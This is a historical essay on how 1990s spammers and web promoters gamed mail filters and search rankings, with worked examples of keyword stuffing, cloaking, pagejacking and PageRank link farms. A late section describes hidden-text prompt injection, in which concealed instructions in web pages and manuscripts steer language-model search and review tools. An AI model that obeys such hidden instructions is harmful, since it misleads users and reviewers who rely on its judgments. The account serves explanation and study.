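# Spam filters and search rankings as early cases of gaming machine learning systems

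## Junk mail, early search engines and the rules that sorted them

Spam is unsolicited bulk mail, and web spam is pages or links made to obtain a search ranking that their content does not merit. Both became common in the second half of the 1990s. Mail providers and search companies used programs to sort messages and pages, and the people who sent junk mail or promoted web sites studied those programs and rewrote their text to get past the filters or rank higher. This contest resembles what researchers now call adversarial machine learning, the study of how people deceive systems that learn from data and how to prevent it. However, most of the programs that people gamed in the 1990s did not learn from data, because their makers had written the rules by hand.

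### Why mail and search were worth gaming

Bulk mail cost its senders almost nothing. Around 1998, a mailing service would send 100,000 messages for under $200, and a list of a million addresses sold for under $100. A seller who cleared $20 on each order needed only ten buyers per 100,000 messages to cover the mailing. Most of the burden fell on recipients. *Learning to Filter Spam E-Mail* (Androutsopoulos, Paliouras and colleagues, 2000) lists wasted time, bandwidth and, for people on dial-up lines, money. It also cites a 1997 study in which spam made up about 10% of the mail reaching a corporate network.

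The incentive to game search engines was visitors. The web was largely academic at first, but .com domains grew from 1.5% of web servers in 1993 to over 60% in 1997, according to Brin and Page's *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (1998). Companies were already counting their visitors by May 1995, when the Los Angeles Times' *Cyberspace For Sale* (1995) reported that one new site, Tribe Z, drew between 7,000 and 10,000 a day. More and more visitors came through search engines. The World Wide Web Worm, an early engine, handled about 1,500 queries a day in the spring of 1994, while AltaVista claimed roughly 20 million a day in November 1997.

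Search engine indexes grew from 110,000 documents to as many as 100 million, but users still looked at only the first few tens of results, as Brin and Page observed, so few people saw pages ranked lower. One search engine, OpenText, reportedly sold companies the top places for particular queries until an uproar ended the practice. Promoters who did not want to pay for a place could try to get one by deceiving the ranking program, and by 1998 numerous firms did this for profit.

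### The Green Card posting

The word "spam" spread because of an episode on Usenet, a decentralised system of discussion boards, or newsgroups, that dates from 1980. On 12 April 1994 Laurence Canter and Martha Siegel, a married couple who practised immigration law in Phoenix, advertised their help with the coming US "green card" lottery. They hired a programmer, whose script posted the advertisement to every newsgroup, according to Templeton's history of the term. A religious warning had gone to every group that January, but theirs was the first deliberate mass posting that people commonly called spam. The service offered little, since anyone could enter the lottery by sending in a postcard with a name and address, according to a WIRED article quoted in *30th anniversary of spam?* (Greenspun, 2024).

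History of Information's *Commercial Spaming Starts with the "Green Card Spam"* puts the number of newsgroups at 5,500 or more. Usenet let a sender place a single copy of a message in several groups, so that a reader would see it once. The lawyers' script posted a separate copy in each group, so people who followed ten groups saw the advertisement ten times. The mail servers of the lawyers' provider crashed, and the provider closed their account. Techdirt (2020) reproduces a notice in which NETCOM, another provider, refused to carry Canter's messages. NETCOM had earlier cautioned him for abusing its system.

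The couple were not discouraged, and by 8 May they had set up a firm called Cybersell to place other people's advertisements on Usenet, according to a San Jose Mercury News report that circulated in Fun_People Archive's *The American Way Raises its Ugly Head* (1994). In June they posted again, to 1,000 groups. This time a programmer, Arnt Gulbrandsen, responded with a "cancelbot", a program that finds copies of a message and sends cancels, the Usenet commands that tell servers to delete a post. An anonymous volunteer known as Cancelmoose began similar work in mid-1994 and posted a public notice of each round of cancels, which won over most readers of the newsgroups on network abuse, according to the Jargon File's *Cancelmoose[tm]*. Eight years later, Canter still maintained that the posting had been very effective advertising, according to Techdirt's *Talking With The Inventor Of Spam* (2002).

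People fighting spam on Usenet came to judge a message by how many copies of it there were, regardless of what it said. The University of Toronto's *A FAQ on our Likely new Usenet spam notices* describes a news server whose software automatically counted postings of the same message, found 120 or more new cases of excess every day, and rejected them. A sender can evade this kind of rule by altering each copy slightly, so that the copies no longer count as the same message.

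### Classifiers, ranking functions and proxies

A classifier is a program that assigns items to classes. For example, a mail filter marks each message as spam or as legitimate mail (mail the recipient wants), and a similar program can mark web pages as web spam or honest. A ranking function gives each item a score and puts the items in order. A search engine scores pages for a query such as "cellular phone" and lists the highest first, and a mail program can rank messages to put the most important at the top of the inbox. Adding a cut-off score turns a ranking function into a classifier.

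Spam filters and search engines both work from features, which are measurable properties of an item, such as whether the word "adult" occurs in a message or how many times a query word occurs in a page's title. No program can directly observe that a message is unwelcome or that a page is useful, so its makers have to use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the quality they care about. The phrase "make money" in a subject line is a proxy for unsolicited mail, and frequent use of the query word is a proxy for a page's being about the subject. A proxy works as long as nobody has a reason to produce the measurable quantity without the quality it stands for, but in the late 1990s many people had such a reason in both mail and search.

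A false positive is a legitimate item that a classifier labels as spam, as when a mail filter deletes a friend's letter or a search engine removes an honest shop's page. The opposite error, a false negative, lets spam through. Fawcett (2003), in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, points out that a false negative in mail causes slight irritation, while a false positive on a server that deletes spam outright can destroy an important message without a trace. This helps spammers, since anyone afraid of losing real mail has to set the filter leniently.

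### Filters written by hand

The simplest filter of the period was a blacklist, a list of senders whose mail the program refused. Spammers often used fake addresses, so a blacklist tended to block addresses they no longer used. Efforts to stop bulk mail could also affect ordinary correspondents. Battilana (1998) wrote *Thoughts on Unsolicited Email Advertising* after an episode of bulk advertising left his own outgoing mail undelivered.

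Keyword rules sorted mail by its text. Microsoft's *OLEXP: How to Configure Inbox Assistant to Filter Messages* explained how to write one in Outlook Express, a free mail program. The user chose the subject line, typed a word or phrase such as "Free", "Make Money" or "Offer", and picked a folder for matching messages. Microsoft's *XCLN: Rules in Outlook Cannot Process Substrings in the Subject Line* documents that in several versions of Outlook, a rule for the word "age" would also catch a subject line containing "package", because the program matched strings inside longer words.

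Outlook also came with built-in junk-mail rules. Microsoft's *OL98: The Junk Sender's Rule Incorrectly Filters Messages* acknowledged that the built-in rule removed wanted mail and that users could not edit its criteria. In the AskWoody forum thread *What are the Junk Email Rules?*, an Outlook 2000 user asked why a friend's note had ended up among her deleted messages. She wondered whether Microsoft was hiding the criteria so that spammers could not write around them. Another member replied that Outlook installed the criteria on every user's disk, in a text file called filters.txt. Any spammer with a copy of Outlook could therefore have read them. The user's best guess was that the note had been deleted because her friend had written "dear friend".

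Androutsopoulos and colleagues tested these Outlook 2000 patterns on 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones from a moderated linguistics mailing list. The patterns caught 53% of the spam, but 12% of the messages they blocked were legitimate. The researchers then treated losing a legitimate message as nine times as bad as having to delete a spam message by hand. The better of two versions of the patterns on this measure caught 39% of the spam. Based on the published percentages, it blocked about 25 legitimate messages and let through about 292 spam messages, for a penalty score of 25 × 9 + 292 = 517. Using no filter would have scored 481, since the user would have deleted all the spam by hand, so the filter was worse than none. Linguistics mail is not typical, so the exact difference matters little, but a good filter should clearly beat having no filter.

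Early spam had predictable subject lines such as "MAKE MONEY FAST!", Fawcett recalls, and simple rules on message headers filtered it out. When filters began to scan message bodies for words like "viagra", spammers wrote "v.ia.g.ra" instead.

### How an early search engine worked

A search engine of the mid-1990s did three jobs. A crawler downloaded pages and collected the links on them to find more. An indexer broke each page into words and built an inverted index, which, like the index of a book, lists the pages where each word appears. When a user entered a query, the engine looked up the lists for the query's words, scored the matching pages with its ranking function and showed them in order of score.

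The ranking functions of commercial search engines are hard to describe with confidence because the companies kept them secret, and Brin and Page quote the chief scientist of Lycos to that effect. Most engines relied on matching keywords. A standard method from library research represented the query and each page by the words they contained, then returned the pages whose words most closely resembled the query. This worked well on controlled collections such as scientific papers. On the web, it favoured very short pages that contained little besides the query. One major engine answered the query "Bill Clinton" with a page that contained a picture and a three-word insult.

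The fullest public account of a ranking function from these years concerns the prototype of Google, which Brin and Page built at Stanford and filled with 24 million pages. For each occurrence of a word, the prototype recorded where it stood: in the title, in the page's address, in the text of a link pointing to the page, or in large or small print. Each type of occurrence had a weight. For a query of one word the text score was

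score = Σ (weight of type *t*) × c(number of occurrences of type *t*)

where the sum runs over the types and c is a function that rises with the count at first and then flattens out. Some invented numbers show the effect. Suppose an occurrence in the title has weight 10 and one in plain text has weight 1, and suppose c equals the count up to 8 and stays at 8 from there on. A page with the word once in its title and four times in its text scores 10 + 4 = 14. A page with the word thirty times in its text and never in its title scores 8. Had c simply been the count, the second page would have won by 30 to 14. For longer queries the prototype also gave more weight to words that stood close together. It then combined the text score with PageRank, a score computed from the links between pages.

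Brin and Page's prototype ranked results with a hand-tuned formula rather than a trained model. They chose the weights themselves, and called finding the right values "something of a black art". Trusted users could rate their search results, and the system stored the ratings, but no algorithm calculated weights from them. When the designers changed the formula, they looked at how the change affected searches that users had already rated, then decided whether to keep it.

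Programs that learned from examples also existed at the time, mostly in research. In 1996 William Cohen published a method that learned rules for sorting mail into folders. In 1998 Sahami and colleagues trained a spam filter with naive Bayes, a classifier that adds up the evidence from each word as if words were independent within a class. Theirs was a learned filter, meaning that a program computed its weights from labelled messages. Androutsopoulos and colleagues, writing in 2000, knew of no other earlier use of machine learning against spam. Outlook used standard rules through its 2002 version, and the 2003 version replaced them with a filter that drew on Microsoft Research's work in text analysis, according to ITPro Today's *Outlook 2003's Junk E-mail Filter*.

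| Year | System | Rules or weights | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | Gulbrandsen's Usenet cancelbot | Hand-set | History of Information |
| 1994–1997 | Keyword search engines | Hand-set, as far as anyone published | Brin and Page |
| 1996 | Cohen's mail-sorting rules | Learned from examples | Androutsopoulos and colleagues |
| 1998 | Google prototype | Hand-set | Brin and Page |
| 1998 | Outlook 98 junk-mail rule | Hand-set | Microsoft |
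| 1998 | Sahami and colleagues' spam filter | Learned from examples | Androutsopoulos and colleagues |
| 2000 | Outlook 2000 keyword patterns | Hand-set | Androutsopoulos and colleagues |

People disagree about whether fooling a hand-set system counts as gaming machine learning, but the opponent's options are much the same in either case. They can change the item that the program judges, like the spammer who put full stops in "viagra". They can change the evidence that others give about the item, for instance by arranging for other pages to link to theirs. If the program learns, they can also change its training data so that it learns the wrong weights. This last option did not exist against Outlook's filters.txt or the Google prototype's weights, and became available only when filters began to train on the mail that spammers sent them.

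## Web pages written to deceive the ranking program

Eric Convey's "Porn sneaks way back on Web" (Boston Herald, 22 May 1996) reported that site operators were loading their pages with hundreds of irrelevant terms so that search engines would list them among legitimate addresses. Convey called this "spamdexing", from "spamming" and "indexing". Wikipedia's *Spamdexing* gives the passage as the earliest known use of the word, but the practice was nearly a year older. FOLDOC's *spamdex* (1997), an entry in an online dictionary of computing, quotes Andrew Leonard of HotWired, who recalled in 1996 that adding the word "sex" a thousand times at the end of a page was enough to attract the attention of engines like Lycos in the summer of 1995.

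Hidden text worked because a search engine's crawler downloads a page's source code, which contains all the text along with instructions for displaying it, while a visitor sees only what the browser draws. A promoter could therefore add words that raised the page's score without putting off readers.

### Keyword stuffing

Keyword stuffing means repeating a search term far more often than a reader would want. On 11 April 1996, Weeks (1996) posted *Handling keyword repetitions* to a mailing list about web robots. Weeks described repeated words in page titles and in large blocks at the bottom of pages, and asked whether search catalogues should index them. The next day, Cobb (1996) suggested in *word spam* that statistics from a word processor's grammar checker might help detect such blocks.

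Louis Monier, who ran the search engine AltaVista at Digital Equipment, joined the discussion a few days later. He was tired of complaints about his results and wanted users to write more specific queries. A vague query like "computers" matched tens of thousands of pages, he explained, and ranking could do little to separate them. Monier (1996) wrote that all the pages with the word in the title and enough mentions in the text would "compete for top spot", which was also useful advice for anyone who wanted their page to rank first.

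How much a page gained by repeating a word depended on the ranking formula. Manning, Raghavan and Schutze's textbook *Introduction to Information Retrieval* says that the first generation of engines relied heavily on tf/idf, which multiplies the number of times a word occurs on a page by a weight that is higher for rarer words. The textbook was written later, but a paper from the period gives its account some support. Pinkerton's *Finding What People Want* reports that his engine, WebCrawler, indexed titles and text with a vector space model, the family of methods to which tf/idf belongs.

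The following example is illustrative and is not any engine's formula. Suppose an engine has indexed 1,000,000 pages and the query word occurs in 1,000 of them. The word's weight is the natural logarithm of the ratio:

weight = ln(1,000,000 / 1,000) = ln(1000) ≈ 6.9

An honest page uses the word three times and a stuffed page uses it 300 times. The table gives their scores under two ways of counting.

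| How the engine counts | Honest page, 3 uses | Stuffed page, 300 uses | Stuffed page's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every occurrence: weight × count | 21 | 2,072 | 100 times |
| Damped: weight × (1 + ln(count)) | 14.5 | 46 | 3.2 times |

Damping greatly reduces the advantage, but the stuffed page still scores higher. A hard cap on the count, like the one in the Google prototype, has a similar effect. If the count stops rising at eight, the stuffed page scores about 55, compared with 21 for the other page, and the spammer has no reason to repeat the word more than eight times.

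Damping can also encourage spammers to fill the space with words on many topics instead of repeating one word. Three hundred copies of one word now score 46 on a single query. If the spammer instead uses 100 different words of the same rarity, three times each, the page scores 14.5 on each of 100 different queries and ties with the honest page on every one.

Alan (1996), another member of the robots list, came across a "red herring page" about ten times in three months while searching for unrelated things. It was a dictionary with "You've been had" at the top. By 1999, businesses were using this technique. Edgar Whipple of AltaVista told the Los Angeles Times for *Take My Site, Please* that placing an entire invisible dictionary in a page's code was one of the most abusive techniques. The same report describes a pornographic site that listed the names of 400 female celebrities in tiny text.

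### The keywords meta tag

A meta tag is a line in a page's source code that describes the page but that the browser does not display. One kind lists keywords for search engines. These keywords could help people find a page with few words to index, such as a page of photographs, and could include misspellings that searchers were likely to type.

At the end of 1995, web authors were still unsure whether the tag did anything. One asked in the mailing-list thread *Re: I, Robot* whether crawlers looked for it, giving the example of a shop whose tag contained the phrase "Laserdiscs sold here!". Martijn Koster of WebCrawler replied on 11 December that crawlers might examine every part of a page, but that in practice "they all do different things" (Koster, 1995).

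By 1997, AltaVista indexed the tag, when a page had one, rather than the page's first hundred lines, according to Stanley's *Keyword Spamming*. Her main example was the site of Heaven's Gate, a cult near San Diego whose members had recently killed themselves. Its keywords tag contained twelve terms, including "ufo", "angels", "freedom" and "Jesus". Eleven of them appeared six times in a row and "millennium" seven times. A person searching for "millennium" would probably have found the site near the top of the results, without seeing the keywords that put it there.

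Stanley also reports that some engines had begun to ignore keywords repeated more than six or seven times in a row, and that Lycos gave lower priority to pages with long strings of repeats. The Heaven's Gate counts are right at that limit, though this may be a coincidence. The limit was easy to get round because it applied only to consecutive repeats. An author who wanted to repeat "London" and "hotels" could alternate them, repeating each word as often as before without using either twice in a row.

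Other authors put words in the tag that were unrelated to the page. Searches for sex were very common, so some sites with no sexual content listed sexual keywords to attract some of those searchers. The definition in World Wide Words also describes hiding words in the comments that programmers leave for each other in a page's code.

Brin and Page concluded in 1998 that attempts to use metadata in web search had "largely failed", because people abused any text that users could not see. They gave no figures, and they were describing their competitors' weakness. But their explanation is convincing, because people wrote the keywords tags for their own pages, and a false keyword could bring them visitors for free.

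### Text in the background colour

A search engine could ignore the keywords tag but not the body of the page, so promoters moved their hidden words there and set them in the background colour. The crawler read them as ordinary text, while visitors saw blank space.

People who discussed crawlers knew about hidden text by 12 April 1996, when Alan proposed excluding all text whose font colour matched the page's background. Stanley found the trick on the Heaven's Gate site, which had many keywords in black on black near the bottom of the page.

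Hiding text in a web page did not always bring visitors. In October 1996 the online magazine The Star Chamber hid suggestive text between the lines of an innocent story about canoeing on the Ipswich River, expecting it to attract large numbers of teenagers. Nearly two years later, in *Baiting spiders* (1998), the magazine admitted that they had not come in large numbers.

Alan's test takes little computing, but it only catches an exact match of colours. A spammer could use a grey so dark that nobody could distinguish it from black, or set black text on a white page and cover the white with a dark image. To catch these, an engine would have to work out what the page looks like, which takes much more computing than reading the code. The other disguise in the Los Angeles Times report, text so small that it showed up as thin lines, passes a colour test. Google's prototype partly addressed this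 by weighting words according to their print size.

Web authors also use hidden text to make pages easier for disabled visitors to use, according to Wikipedia. A search engine that removed every page with invisible words would therefore remove some legitimate pages.

### Doorway pages

The promotion guide *Doorway pages*, which the Internet Archive copied in December 2000, describes a doorway page as one whose only purpose is to rank well for a particular query and send the visitor on to the real site. These pages usually contained a sales pitch with carefully placed keywords, and they sent the visitor on through a "click here" link or an automatic redirect.

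A company's home page has to introduce the company and can have only one title, so it cannot be the best match for fifty different queries. Doorways got around this limit because each one could have the right title and words for a single query, and software could produce them quickly. The engine indexed what appeared to be fifty specialised pages, all of which led visitors to the same shop.

Doorway pages were well established by 30 March 1999, when Danny Sullivan, the editor of the newsletter Search Engine Watch, gave a talk about manipulation. His outline, *The Dark Side Of Search* (Sullivan, 1999), lists them separately from meta tag spamming and content spamming. They may be several years older. Search Engine Land's *Doorway pages* is a first-person account of making them on a large scale years before Google existed, and it maintains that nobody considered them spam at the time. This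 is a much later recollection by someone with a reason to be lenient, so it is weak evidence for the date. It does show that opinion changed, since Google now prohibits doorway pages and in 2006 removed BMW's German site from its results for using them.

### Cloaking

With cloaking, a web server gives a search engine's crawler a different page from the one it gives visitors. Crawlers of the 1990s sent an identifier with each page request, and a cloaking server checked for it. If the server found one, it sent a page with keywords and layout designed to rank well. Otherwise it sent the ordinary page, which might be about car parts or pornography.

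In 1999 the Los Angeles Times described cloaking as the latest technique. Whipple called it "spoon-feeding" and said that AltaVista had taken a long time to diagnose it. Cloaking was hard to spot because an engineer who opened a suspicious result in a browser would see the visitor's version, which contained none of the text that had earned the ranking. Tests for hidden text did not help either, because the crawler's version could display all its keywords openly.

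Search engines responded by disguising their crawlers as ordinary users. According to Whipple, this defeated most spoon-feeding, but an engine that downloads a page twice, once openly and once in disguise, has to decide how much difference between the copies is suspicious. Many honest sites change their advertisements or headlines between visits, and some send different pages to visitors in different countries.

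Promoters also cloaked to protect their trade secrets, since any rival could open a well-tuned doorway page in a browser and copy it. As the *Doorway pages* guide explains, cloaking prevented this and also kept visitors from seeing an ugly page.

In 1998 it emerged that State Farm, a large American insurance company, was cloaking, which means giving search engines different pages from the ones visitors saw. Most search companies decided to allow this as long as the text they indexed related to the actual page, so they were judging cloaking by whether it misled visitors. This was reasonable, but the policy probably required people to look at individual cases, because a program can compare two copies of a page far more easily than it can judge whether the difference between them is misleading.

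### The optimisation trade and the engines' penalties

D. R. Peck, the San Diego consultant who cloaked State Farm's pages, had earlier built an online directory of all 3,800 auto repair shops in San Diego County. He expected it to appear on the first page of results for "San Diego", "auto" and "repair", but it was not in the top 100 on any engine he tried. Peck studied how the engines ranked pages, added dozens of invisible keywords and put certain words in a particular order. His site then reached first place consistently, and he set up a firm to do the same for others.

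His case suggests that not all manipulation is fraud. If his account is right, his directory was the best answer to the query, and the engines ranked it properly only after he had deceived them. Peck told the newspaper that a good site would never outrank an optimised one. He was selling optimisation, but a manager at a California telecommunications dealer who had used the same techniques agreed: "If you don't do this, you're nowhere."

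Site owners had reason to want a high ranking. In a study at the University of Washington, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni found that half of all clicks from search engines went to the top ten results and more than 90% went to the top fifty. A site in 200th place was competing with thousands of others for less than a tenth of the clicks.

By 1997, even web design companies found that customers wanted pages that both looked good and ranked well. Promoters learned the ranking rules by changing pages and watching the results. Pringle and colleagues made this approach systematic in 1998.

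In response, the search engines Infoseek and Lycos lowered the rank of pages that repeated keywords. Kris Carpenter, who ran search products at Excite, said in 1999 that dealing with manipulation had become the most time-consuming activity in the business. She also called the promoters "both outlaws and partners", since a well-organised page is easier to index.

There is little independent evidence of how well the penalties worked. In April 1998 Infoseek (1998) announced that it had won a comparison by Search Engine Watch, which had entered "Monica Lewinsky" into five engines. Spam or irrelevant pages made up 10% of Infoseek's results and 30% of its nearest competitor's. The comparison used a single query, and Infoseek publicised the result because it had won. If the survey covered the first ten results, the difference was two pages. The 30% may be the more telling figure, because the other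 three engines did no better.

### Marchiori on "search engine persuasion"

In 1997 Massimo Marchiori, a mathematician at the University of Padua, wrote two papers about what he called "search engine persuasion", which meant tuning pages to trick a search engine into ranking them higher. One of them, *Security of World Wide Web Search Engines*, appeared at a conference on the reliability and safety of software. Marchiori treated a bad search result as the work of an opponent, whereas researchers had generally thought of it as a failure to measure relevance.

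The other paper, Marchiori's *The Quest for Correct Information on the Web*, points out that the engines' defences hurt good pages whose authors had never tried to influence the rankings. Engines had begun to penalise pages that ranked "too high", and they published less and less about how they scored pages.

Marchiori's remedy was to score a page partly by what a reader could reach from it. The total score of a page A is

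information(A) = text score(A) + hyper score(A)

where the text score is whatever an existing engine calculates, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the hyper score comes from the pages that A links to. A reader has to click and wait to get to those pages, so they count for less than the text of A itself. If A links to pages B₁, B₂, B₃ and so on, in order from the best text score to the worst, then

hyper score(A) = F × text(B₁) + F² × text(B₂) + F³ × text(B₃) + …

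where F is a "fading factor" between 0 and 1. Because each further link counts for less, a page cannot get an unlimited score by adding links.

A spammer can raise a page's score by making a near-copy of the page and linking to it. Suppose both pages have a text score of 0.8 and the fading factor F is 0.75. The link raises the first page's total from 0.8 to 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 1.4. To prevent this, Marchiori proposed separate fading factors for links within a site and links to other sites. In his final settings, the internal factor was 0, so the copy added nothing, and the external factor was 0.75. He argued that external links were safe because they were outside the site owner's direct control.

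That argument has a serious gap, because site owners choose which other sites to link to, even though they don't control what those sites contain. The spammer in the example could link to the best honest page on the subject, with a text score of 0.8, and gain the same 0.6 as before, or register a second domain name and put the copy there. Marchiori expected his method to make sites improve their connections to the rest of the web, and some would have done so. Others would have added a list of good links to a bad page, perhaps hidden in the background colour.

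Marchiori's experiment does show that the method improved ordinary searches. Thirty people each chose five topics and entered queries. For each of five search engines, they saw two lists of ten results without knowing which was which. One was the engine's own list, and the other was made by his program, which reordered the engine's first 100 results. They rated every list from 0 to 100. The engines' own lists averaged 63.8, and the reordered lists averaged 76.7. Lycos gained the most, at 16.4 points, and Excite the least, at 5.1. AltaVista and Infoseek were not in the test because they did not reveal their scores.

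However, these ratings came from a web where nobody had yet written pages to exploit the hyper score. Testing the method's security would have required an opponent, such as a group of promoters who knew the formula and tried to beat it. The improvement found without one is only an upper estimate of what the method would have achieved once promoters had adapted to it.

### The 1999 pagejacking case

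One extreme deception of the period required no knowledge of ranking formulas. In September 1999 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) filed a complaint against Carlos Pereira of Portugal and an Australian company that ran pornographic sites. According to the FTC (1999), Pereira copied other people's web pages, including the text, images and meta tags, and put the copies on servers where crawlers would find them. The FTC said his only change to each copy was to add a hidden line of JavaScript that immediately sent visitors to a pornographic site, usually one belonging to the Australian company.

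In one example, an AltaVista search for children's medieval books returned two listings for "Gloriana's Book Store" with the same description. One led to the shop and the other to Pereira's copy, which redirected visitors to pornography. The crawler had evidently indexed the copy's text without following the redirect, whereas a visitor's browser followed it at once.

Copying had two advantages over stuffing. A copy of a legitimate page lacks the odd statistics that an engine can look for in a stuffed page, such as too many repeats or words that do not form sentences. It also keeps whatever made the original rank well, so the copier does not need to know what that was. The FTC's *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiff Federal Trade Commission's Motion* (1999) estimates that Pereira had copied over 25 million pages. At that scale, the scheme would bring in visitors even if most of the copies ranked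 badly.

The sites made it hard for visitors to leave by disabling the browser's "back" button and making the "close" button open more pornography. The FTC believed that the defendants earned money from page views, clicks and sales, and noted that the operators of such sites often paid people like Pereira to send them traffic. The copying also hurt the owners of the original pages. The Los Angeles Times (1999) reported that a lawyer for the gaming site Adrenaline Vault, which was considering selling a share of the business for more than $20 million, claimed that it had lost thousands of dollars a day in value.

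Ordinary users seem to have noticed the scheme before the authorities did. An FTC investigator read about it in a news article, contacted David Landrigan, whom the article quoted, and received a list of examples. On 22 and 24 May 1999, the investigator searched AltaVista for "kids Internet games" to see the redirection firsthand, according to the FTC's declaration (1999).

The FTC accused Pereira of deceiving consumers, not the search engine. By manipulating the results, it argued, he had falsely told people that they would find children's songs or recipes on his pages. On this view, a search listing is a claim by the page's owner, much like a label on a package. The court never tested the argument in a contested trial. It issued a permanent injunction against the company and its director by default, and another Australian, Gregory Lasrado, settled without admitting a violation. The FTC announced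 that his settlement prohibited him from misrepresenting the contents of his pages "through the use of meta tags or other means". Pereira evaded the Portuguese authorities.

### Hidden text for language models

Hidden text has become useful again because people now ask language models to read web pages and documents for them. *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (Nestaas et al., 2024) showed that specially written text on web pages could make search services built on language models promote one product and discredit its competitors. In July 2025, research manuscripts were found to contain hidden instructions telling any language model a reviewer might use to review the paper favourably. The instructions were in white or tiny type, as web spammers' hidden text was in 1996.

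The text is hidden in the same way, but it works differently. Search engines in the 1990s could only count hidden words and add them to a score, while a language model may follow instructions in a hidden sentence. A writer who wants a good review can therefore ask for one directly instead of guessing which words a good paper contains.

Damping and limits on repetition don't protect a language model, because one sentence of instructions can be enough. Alan's proposal to discard text in the background colour would still remove many of the hidden instructions. But an instruction can also work in visible text, in a paragraph that a hurried person skips and a model reads in full. The writer has one new disadvantage, which is that a language model may ignore an instruction or report it to the user, whereas in 1996 an extra keyword always added to the count, up to the engine's limit.

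## Links made to order and the limits of PageRank

Page authors controlled their own hidden text, doorway pages and keyword tags. Links from other sites looked safer because other people made them. A bookshop could call itself the best in Ohio on its own page, but it could not easily get a newspaper or a university library to link to it. Scholars had long measured papers by their citations, and Brin and Page applied the same reasoning to the web.

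In late 1996, Lycos was already ranking sites partly by how many other sites linked to them, according to Metaxas's *On the Evolution of Search Engine Rankings*. Spammers responded with link farms, sets of pages created to raise the link-based score of a target page. Link farms can inflate a plain count because it gives a link from a brand-new page the same weight as one from Yahoo's home page. PageRank was meant to fix this by giving more weight to links from pages that had good incoming links themselves.

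### The formula and the random surfer

PageRank scores a page by the number and the scores of the pages that link to it. The formula that Brin and Page published is

PR(A) = (1 − d) + d × (PR(T1)/C(T1) + … + PR(Tn)/C(Tn))

Here A is the page being scored and T1 to Tn are the pages that link to it. PR(T1) is the score of T1, and C(T1) is the number of outgoing links on T1, so each page divides its score equally among the pages it links to. The damping factor d is a number between 0 and 1, usually 0.85. A page with a score of 4 and ten outgoing links therefore adds 0.85 × 4/10 = 0.34 to the score of each page it links to.

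Every score depends on other scores, so the computer starts from a guess, applies the formula to all the pages, and repeats this until the scores settle. For 26 million pages, this took a few hours on a medium-sized workstation.

The formula also describes an imaginary "random surfer". She starts on a random page and keeps clicking links at random, never pressing the back button, until she gets bored and starts again on another random page. A page's PageRank corresponds to how often she visits it. With d at 0.85, she follows a link 85% of the time and restarts about once every seven pages.

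The paper mistakenly calls d the probability that the surfer gets bored, but in the formula that probability is 1 − d. It also says that the scores of all pages add up to one, but the printed formula gives an average score of 1, provided every page has an outgoing link. Scores with an average of 1 are easier to read, since a score of 12 means 12 times the average.

### What the inventors claimed

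PageRank had an early reputation for being highly resistant to web spam, as Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004) recall in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*. Its inventors made a narrower claim in section 6.1 of *The PageRank Citation Ranking* (Page, Brin, Motwani and Winograd, 1998), a Stanford technical report. The claim comes just after they describe personalised versions of PageRank, in which the bored surfer restarts only from a chosen page or group of pages. They had tried this with the home pages of Netscape and the computer scientist John McCarthy.

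The report calls these personalised versions "virtually immune" to manipulation by commercial interests. To get a high score, a page would need a link from an important page or from many unimportant ones. In their paper on the Google prototype, Brin and Page likewise write that restarting from a single page or a group of pages can make it "nearly impossible" to mislead the system deliberately. Neither claim covers the ordinary version, in which the surfer can restart anywhere.

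Section 6.1 also discusses a compromise in which the surfer restarts from the front page of any web server. The inventors conceded that a manipulator could beat this version fairly easily by creating many servers that all pointed at one site. They thought the problem of people buying links on important sites was under control because links cost money.

### A link farm of 100 pages

The ordinary version has the same weakness as the compromise, and exploiting it is cheaper because the manipulator needs only pages, not servers. Suppose a spammer creates 100 farm pages and a target page, and nobody else links to any of them. A page with no incoming links scores 1 − d = 0.15. If each farm page has one link, to the target, it passes on 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275. The target scores

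0.15 + 100 × 0.1275 = 12.9

The spammer can do better by having the target link back to all 100 farm pages and nowhere else. If T is the target's score and F is the score of each farm page, then

T = (1 − d) + 100 × d × F

F = (1 − d) + d × T/100

Putting the second equation into the first gives T = (1 + 100d)/(1 + d) = 86/1.85, or about 46.5.

| Links | Target's score | Compared with a page nobody links to |
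|---|---|---|
| None coming in | 0.15 | 1 |
| 100 farm pages link to the target | 12.9 | 86 times |
| The target also links back to all 100 and nowhere else | 46.5 | 310 times |

In the last arrangement, a surfer who lands anywhere in the farm cannot leave by clicking links. She goes back and forth between the target and the farm pages until she gets bored.

The farm's advantage comes entirely from the 0.15 that every page receives for existing. In the closed farm, each farm page scores about 0.545, and the 101 pages together score 101, the same as 101 average pages. The links only keep that score inside the farm and concentrate nearly half of it on the target. If the surfer never restarts on the spammer's pages, the 0.15 disappears from both equations. They become T = 100 × d × F and F = d × T/100, which give T = d² × T, so T must be zero. The immunity claim is therefore partly right, because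 without a link from outside, such a farm scores zero however the spammer arranges its internal links.

Gyöngyi and colleagues ranked about 31 million sites from AltaVista's August 2003 crawl by PageRank. The top 86 sites held 5% of the total score and the next 665 held another 5%, so a typical site in the second group had about 2,300 times the average score. Each page added to a closed farm raises the target's score by about 0.46 times the average, so a farm would have needed roughly 5,100 members to put its target in that group.

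These members would have to be sites, but sites could be very easy to create. AltaVista treated roughly every host name as a separate site, and the owner of one domain can create as many host names as he likes. Gyöngyi and colleagues describe spammers with thousands of host names made of phrases about camera cases, all leading to the same machine. Those names were meant to match search words, but they could also have served as a link farm. When the researchers checked a sample of the second group by hand, almost 20% of the sites were spam, so the inventors had been right about what people could do by creating many servers.

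Google may never have been open to this simple attack. In *Graph Ranking and the Cost of Sybil Defense*, Farach-Colton, Farach-Colton and colleagues (2018) write that, to the best of their knowledge, Google never ranked web searches with the version of PageRank that restarts anywhere, partly because it was so easy to spam. They cite only one source for this, and outsiders cannot easily check it because Google kept its formula secret. If they are right, the calculation applies to the published formula and to engines that copied it, but Google could still have been manipulated through links from real pages.

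### Link bombs

Google's prototype also used anchor text, the words a reader clicks to follow a link. It credited those words to the page the link pointed to, and indexed 259 million pieces of anchor text. This helped it find images, as well as pages its crawler had not yet visited. Metaxas gives the example of IBM, whose home page did not mention that it was a computer company, although many people linked to it with words like "computer manufacturer".

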